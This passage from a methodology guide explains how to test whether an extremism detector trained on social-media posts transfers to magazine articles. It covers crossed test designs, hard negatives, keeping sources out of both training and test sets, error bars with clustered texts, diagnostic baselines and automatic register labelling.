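But an invariant detector can still look biased if the extremist posts and articles in the test differ in how extreme they are. Suppose it catches 95% of texts that call for violence and 60% of texts that merely approve of it, in both registers. If 80% of the extremist posts but only 20% of the extremist articles call for violence, its recall is 88% on posts and 67% on articles. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) makes the general point that groups can differ in their raw rates even when every item of a test is invariant. Posts and articles should therefore be compared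 at the same level of extremism. Any difference that remains is a reason to inspect the texts, but not yet proof of a fault.

Ikram and Haig apply this idea to text classifiers by treating each platform as a group. They have not yet run their plan on real comments, but they simulated platforms that expressed the same underlying sentiment in different ways. An index that pooled the uncorrected scores gave the wrong sign for overall sentiment on an average of 13.8 of 60 days, compared with 0.8 days for an index that corrected for each platform. The simulation shows only that the problem can be serious, because they invented the differences between platforms and gave the corrected index the exact size of those differences, which a real study would have to estimate.

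In practice, a model can also perform about equally well on different kinds of text. Ikram and Haig cite research on 120 people who shared both their Facebook posts and their text messages. Six of eight language models produced estimates that matched the people's own reports about equally well whether they were based on the posts or the messages.

### The crossed design

If all the extremist texts in a test are articles and all the harmless ones are posts, nobody can tell whether a detector recognises extremism or formal prose. A crossed design avoids this by including harmful and harmless texts in every register, which here gives four cells: extremist articles, harmless articles, extremist posts and harmless posts.

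| | Posts | Magazine articles |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist | Posts that urge support for a violent group | Articles that urge support for a violent group |
| Not extremist | Posts by reporters, scholars, religious or political writers, and opponents of the group | News features, academic articles, mainstream religious or political magazines, and essays against the group |

The harmless cells should consist mainly of hard negatives, which resemble the extremist texts in topic and form. Each kind tests for a different mistake. News features quote propaganda without endorsing it, and scholarly articles use the group's vocabulary. Mainstream religious magazines cite the same scripture, while political magazines can be just as angry and one-sided. Counter-extremist essays repeat the group's arguments to refute them.

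Each of the four kinds should make up the same share of the harmless posts as of the harmless articles, for example 25 texts of each kind in both. If the harmless posts were mostly about football and the harmless articles mostly about jihadism, false positives would be more common on articles than on posts even if register had no effect.

Texts carefully matched on date and topic can still differ in genre. Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, studied articles from pro-Russian propaganda sites and mainstream newspapers. The two collections matched in date and covered the same war and similar topics. But more than three-quarters of the propaganda was opinion writing, while the newspapers had over six times the share of straight reporting. In an earlier analysis, a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 98.5% accuracy, which Faye and colleagues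 find suspicious. The classifier may have learned to tell opinion from reporting. Newspaper columns about the war would have been better negatives.

All four cells should cover the same period and, where possible, the same events, so that a detector can't rely on dates as it could with the Russian propaganda tweets. Ikram and Haig use windows of 48 hours and two weeks around each event. Magazines appear less often, so a window of two or three months is more realistic for them.

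Within each register, the harmful and harmless texts should have similar lengths. Articles will still be longer than posts, since cutting them to the length of a tweet would remove part of what makes them articles. To measure how much of a drop in performance comes from length, the company can add long forum posts and short article passages as extra groups.

The design can't hold authorship constant. Supporters write most of the posts and professional propagandists write most of the articles, so a difference between the cells partly reflects who wrote the texts. Ikram and Haig face the same problem because users choose their platform. Some ideologues and journalists write both posts and essays, and even a small set of their texts would help to separate the effect of register from the effect of author.

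### Keeping sources apart

If the company sets aside a random part of its articles for testing, articles from the same issue will be split between the training and test sets. The classifier can then score well by recognising the source, as a classifier trained on the Waseem tweets could by recognising the prolific accounts.

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, measured how large this effect can be. They trained RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, to tell reliable from unreliable news, giving each article the label of its website. The table gives the model's accuracy on articles, where guessing would score 50%.

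| Training and test articles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random split, true labels | 96.9% |
| Random split, labels shuffled between websites | 95.0% |
| No website in both training and test | 80.4% |

In the second row, the labels were meaningless, so the classifier could succeed only by memorising which website had which label. It did almost as well as with the true labels. The result in the third row ranged from below 60% to above 90%, depending on which websites Zhou and colleagues held out. The classifier did better on websites that resembled training websites with the same label. A test with one held-out magazine could therefore give an unusually high or low result, and the company should repeat it with different magazines.

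In *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations* (2023), a BERT classifier of political leaning also did worse on unseen outlets, scoring 0.516 compared with 0.749 on a random split. Such a comparison is cleanest when the test articles stay the same. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020) describes a design with 1,200 test articles from 12 outlets, in which the training set either includes other articles from those outlets or leaves them out.

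Deciding what counts as one source takes some judgement. *Disentangling Structure and Style* (2023) merged outlets owned by the same company and took equal numbers of test articles from each outlet. Merging by owner would also make *Dabiq* and *Rumiyah* one source, since the same ISIS media arm published both. A detector trained on one and tested on the other may recognise the house style. Testing whether it works on jihadist magazines in general requires a magazine from another publisher, such as *Inspire*, which a branch of al-Qaeda published.

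Quotations can also put the same passage in both the training and test sets. A supporter's post in the training set may copy a paragraph from an article in the test set, or a news report may quote it. The company can search for shared runs of, say, ten words and put all connected texts in the same set. It should ignore scripture in this search, because one popular verse could link hundreds of unrelated texts.

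Zhou and colleagues found no clear loss of accuracy as the gap between training and test dates grew. They still recommend splitting by date as well as by source, because a stronger model might memorise events that many outlets cover. In their data, more than 60 outlets covered the same trade agreement within two days.

Once the sources are separate, the company can hold out one register at a time. It trains one version of the detector on posts, another on articles and a third on both, using training sets of the same size, and tests all three on the same four cells. If it prompts a language model instead, it can vary the register of the examples in the prompt.

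### A worked example

Suppose the company has trained its detector on posts and collected 100 new texts for each cell. The counts are invented.

| | Extremist texts flagged | Other texts flagged | Recall minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 85 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Magazine articles | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.10 |

The last column shows how well the detector separates extremist texts from others. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags both kinds equally often. Unlike precision, it doesn't depend on how many texts of each kind the company has collected.

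The detector is much worse at separating harmful from harmless content in articles than in posts, with a difference of 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. A uniform drop in scores can't fully explain this, because it would have lowered both the true-positive and false-positive rates, but the false-positive rate doubled.

To judge how much of the difference could be chance, the company needs its standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a proportion p measured on n independent items as √(p(1 − p)/n). The variances of the four proportions add up, so the standard error of the difference is

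√((0.85 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 100) ≈ 0.084

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.44 to 0.76, so the loss is far too large to be due to chance. For the articles alone, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.23, so the detector may be unable to separate harmful articles from harmless ones.

Suppose the company had used articles about gardening and football as negatives, and the detector had flagged only 2 of them. The magazine figure would be 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38, and the loss would seem to be 0.32 instead of 0.60. The detector's recall would still be 40%, but the test with these easy negatives would not measure its false alarms on articles about extremism.

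If 5% of the harmless magazines on a hosting service deal with extremism and the rest are off-topic, the overall false-positive rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2%, or 3.4%. The company can use this overall rate to plan how many moderators it needs. It should use the 30% rate for harmless magazines about extremism to estimate how often the detector flags the work of journalists and scholars.

The 30 false positives may also be unevenly spread. If 20 of them are among the 25 news features, the detector flags 80% of those articles but only 13% of the other harmless ones. This would suggest that it reacts to quoted propaganda, which often causes false positives on web pages too.

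*Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against normal-approximation intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. If a classifier flags 2 of 100 articles, for example, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.7% to 4.7% for the flag rate, which can't be negative. The Wilson interval always stays between 0% and 100%, and in this case runs from 0.6% to 7.0%.

### Texts that are not independent

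The calculation treats every text as independent evidence, but articles from one magazine share editors, a vocabulary and often an author. If the detector misses one article in an issue, it is more likely to miss others in it. A hundred articles from ten issues therefore contain less information than a hundred from unrelated sources.

With clusters of equal size m, the variance grows by a factor of

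1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the detector's results on two texts from the same cluster. Suppose each article cell has ten articles from each of ten issues, and ρ is 0.2. The factor is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 100 articles count for about as much as 36 independent ones. If every post comes from a different account, only the two article cells need the correction, and the interval for the difference widens to between 0.36 and 0.84.

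The correlation can be stronger than this. Miller calculated standard errors for language models on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for questions that shared a passage made the standard error about three times as large. If the same happened here, the interval would run from 0.11 to 1.09. A loss above 0.70 would mean that the detector flags harmless articles more often than extremist ones. The company could still conclude that the detector does worse on articles, but it would know little about how much worse.

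In practice, clusters differ in size and nobody knows ρ in advance. Ikram and Haig plan to use a cluster bootstrap, which the company could adapt. A program draws whole issues and accounts at random, with replacement, recalculates the difference, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method works poorly with few clusters. If all the extremist articles come from one publisher, the result applies to that publisher, and whether it holds for other extremist magazines is a matter of judgement that no formula can settle.

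Detecting smaller losses requires much larger tests. With error rates like those above and independent texts, the company would need about 550 texts per cell for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10. With ten articles per issue and a correlation of 0.2, it would need about 1,200. There may not be that many, since Araque and Iglesias's collection of ISIS magazine texts has only 316. *evalci* (2026) notes that many standard test sets for language processing are too small to detect the differences that papers report.

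Comparing two detectors takes fewer texts if both run on the same texts, because the company can then analyse the difference between their results on each text. If the results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with separate sets of texts.

### Baselines and other diagnostics

The worked example shows a large loss but not its cause. One way to look for causes is to train simple baselines on the same texts as the detector. A surface-only baseline uses only function words (such as "the", "of" and "we"), punctuation or length. These features don't capture an argument for joining a violent group, so if the baseline separates the extremist articles from the others as well as the detector does, the two cells probably differ in style. The company should also train such a baseline on part of the test set and try it on sources in the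 rest, since this can reveal differences that are absent from the training data.

A topic-only baseline is a classifier given only a text's nouns, or a list of topics assigned by another program. If it does as well as the detector, the test can't show that the detector recognises anything beyond the subject. Zhou and colleagues ran a simple word-count model on Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, which reached 86.9% accuracy, slightly more than the 86.4% reported for BERT. On another collection, the words that most strongly indicated unreliable news included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner".

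A simple baseline can do well even if the test has no flaw. Extremist writers may use "we" and "they" more often than other writers, which would be expected if the definition of extremism includes hostility to an out-group. The company should read the texts and check whether these words would still distinguish extremist writing from a fiery but lawful political magazine.

The simplest baseline gives every text the same label. Faye and colleagues tested a small text-only network on random articles, on new sources, on sources with a different political leaning and on sources with a different credibility rating. Its accuracy was 79.45% on two of these test sets and 20.54% on the other two, the same as a program that labels every article propaganda or every article mainstream. Their main system also uses genre, topic and persuasion techniques. They conclude that these features make it more robust,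 but its accuracy never exceeded 79.45% either, so no version beat the better of the two constant labels.

ROC AUC shows whether a new threshold could help, but the counts in the worked example are not enough to calculate the AUC. A detector that flags 40% of extremist articles and 30% of other articles at one threshold could have an AUC anywhere from 0.28 to 0.82. The company should calculate the AUC from the scores themselves, separately for posts and articles. It should also report the error rates at the old threshold and at a new one chosen on articles outside the test set.

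If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the texts that score around 0.8 are extremist. To check this, the company can group the texts in each register by score and compare each group's average score with its share of extremist texts. It first has to adjust for prevalence, because half the texts in this test are extremist, far more than on any real platform.

The most useful comparison may be with a model trained on articles. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call the loss along a row of a cross-dataset matrix the source drop, and the loss down a column, against a model trained for the new domain, the target drop. If a model trained on articles from other publishers separates the test articles by 0.55, the loss in the worked example splits into two parts:

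0.70 − 0.10 = (0.70 − 0.55) + (0.55 − 0.10)

Of the 0.60 drop, 0.15 is due to articles being harder even for a model trained on them, and 0.45 is due to training on posts instead of articles. If the model trained on articles had also scored only 0.10 on them, none of the drop would be due to training on posts. Either the articles would be hard for any such model, or the model trained on them would have had too little training data.

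Calderon and colleagues measured both drops in more than 14,000 transfers between domains, covering seven tasks such as sentiment analysis and summarisation. A large source drop often occurred just because the new domain was harder. Models given examples in a prompt usually lost less than fine-tuned ones. On one sentiment task, the best fine-tuned model fell from 74.4 within a domain to 47.2 across domains, while GPT-3.5 fell from 52.7 to 51.9. The tasks did not include extremism detection, but the result is a good reason to test a prompted model alongside a fine-tuned one.

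### Labelling registers automatically

The company knows which texts came from Twitter, but pages in a large web crawl aren't labeled as sermons, editorials or research articles. The company can use a register classifier to find hard negatives in the crawl and to check whether the harmful and harmless articles contain a similar mix of registers. That check would have exposed the mismatch in Faye and colleagues' data.

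Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) released the Multilingual CORE corpora for training register classifiers in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*. The corpora contain 72,504 web documents in 16 languages, with about two-thirds of the documents in English. Annotators labelled each document with one or more of 25 registers, including news reports, opinion blogs, religious blogs or sermons, and research articles.

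The multilingual register classifier reached a micro-F1 (F1 pooled over all labels) of 77% averaged over five languages, and 72% for English. Larger models did no better. Human annotators don't fully agree on registers either. Two annotators agreed on about 80% of documents in the Finnish, French and Swedish collections, and at least three of four crowd workers agreed on 69% of the English texts.

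Many documents are ambiguous or mix registers, such as a recipe that begins with a personal story. When Henriksson and colleagues removed the 24% of documents with the least certain labels, F1 rose to about 90%. This figure overstates accuracy on clear documents, because they chose what to remove with a program that flags labels that strongly disagree with a classifier's predictions, and removing those documents is bound to raise the score.

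Keeping only the confident cases in a test would be a mistake. The program marked most documents as uncertain in the class for news and opinion blogs or editorials, which is probably the closest to magazine commentary. A classifier trained only on the confident cases also did much worse on the full collection, with an F1 of 59%.

The standard classifier processes only the first 512 tokens, so the company should split a magazine into articles before labelling it. The classifier also associates some topic words with particular registers, such as "cycling" with online discussions. Choosing negatives by register label may therefore bring in unwanted topics, so a person should check every text in the final test.

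### Matching results to causes

Some patterns have several possible explanations, and more than one cause can be present at once. The table lists the most likely cause of each pattern and a way to check for it.

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and false-positive rate both fall on articles, but AUC doesn't | Formal prose lowers all the scores | Choose a new threshold on separate articles |
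| AUC falls on articles, and a model trained on articles does much better | The detector relies on cues specific to posts | Add labelled articles to the training data |
| AUC falls on articles, and a model trained on articles does no better | The articles are hard to judge, or the article model had too little training data | Check reader agreement and train on more articles |
| Recall differs between registers, but not at the same level of extremism | The posts and articles differ in how extremist they are | Report results for each level |
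| Many false positives on hard negatives, few on off-topic articles | The detector recognises the topic or the group's vocabulary | Train with matched negatives |
| False positives concentrated in news features | The detector reacts to quoted propaganda | Remove the quotations and score the features again |
| Good results on familiar outlets, poor results on new ones | The detector recognises sources | Hold out different outlets and repeat |
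| Correct scores for passages, wrong ones for whole articles | The program cuts off the text or combines the scores badly | Change how it splits and combines |
| A surface-only baseline does as well as the detector | The harmful and harmless texts differ in style | Choose better-matched negatives |
| A large loss on real articles, but none on rewritten pairs | Topic, author, source or length matters more than register | Compare posts and articles by the same authors |
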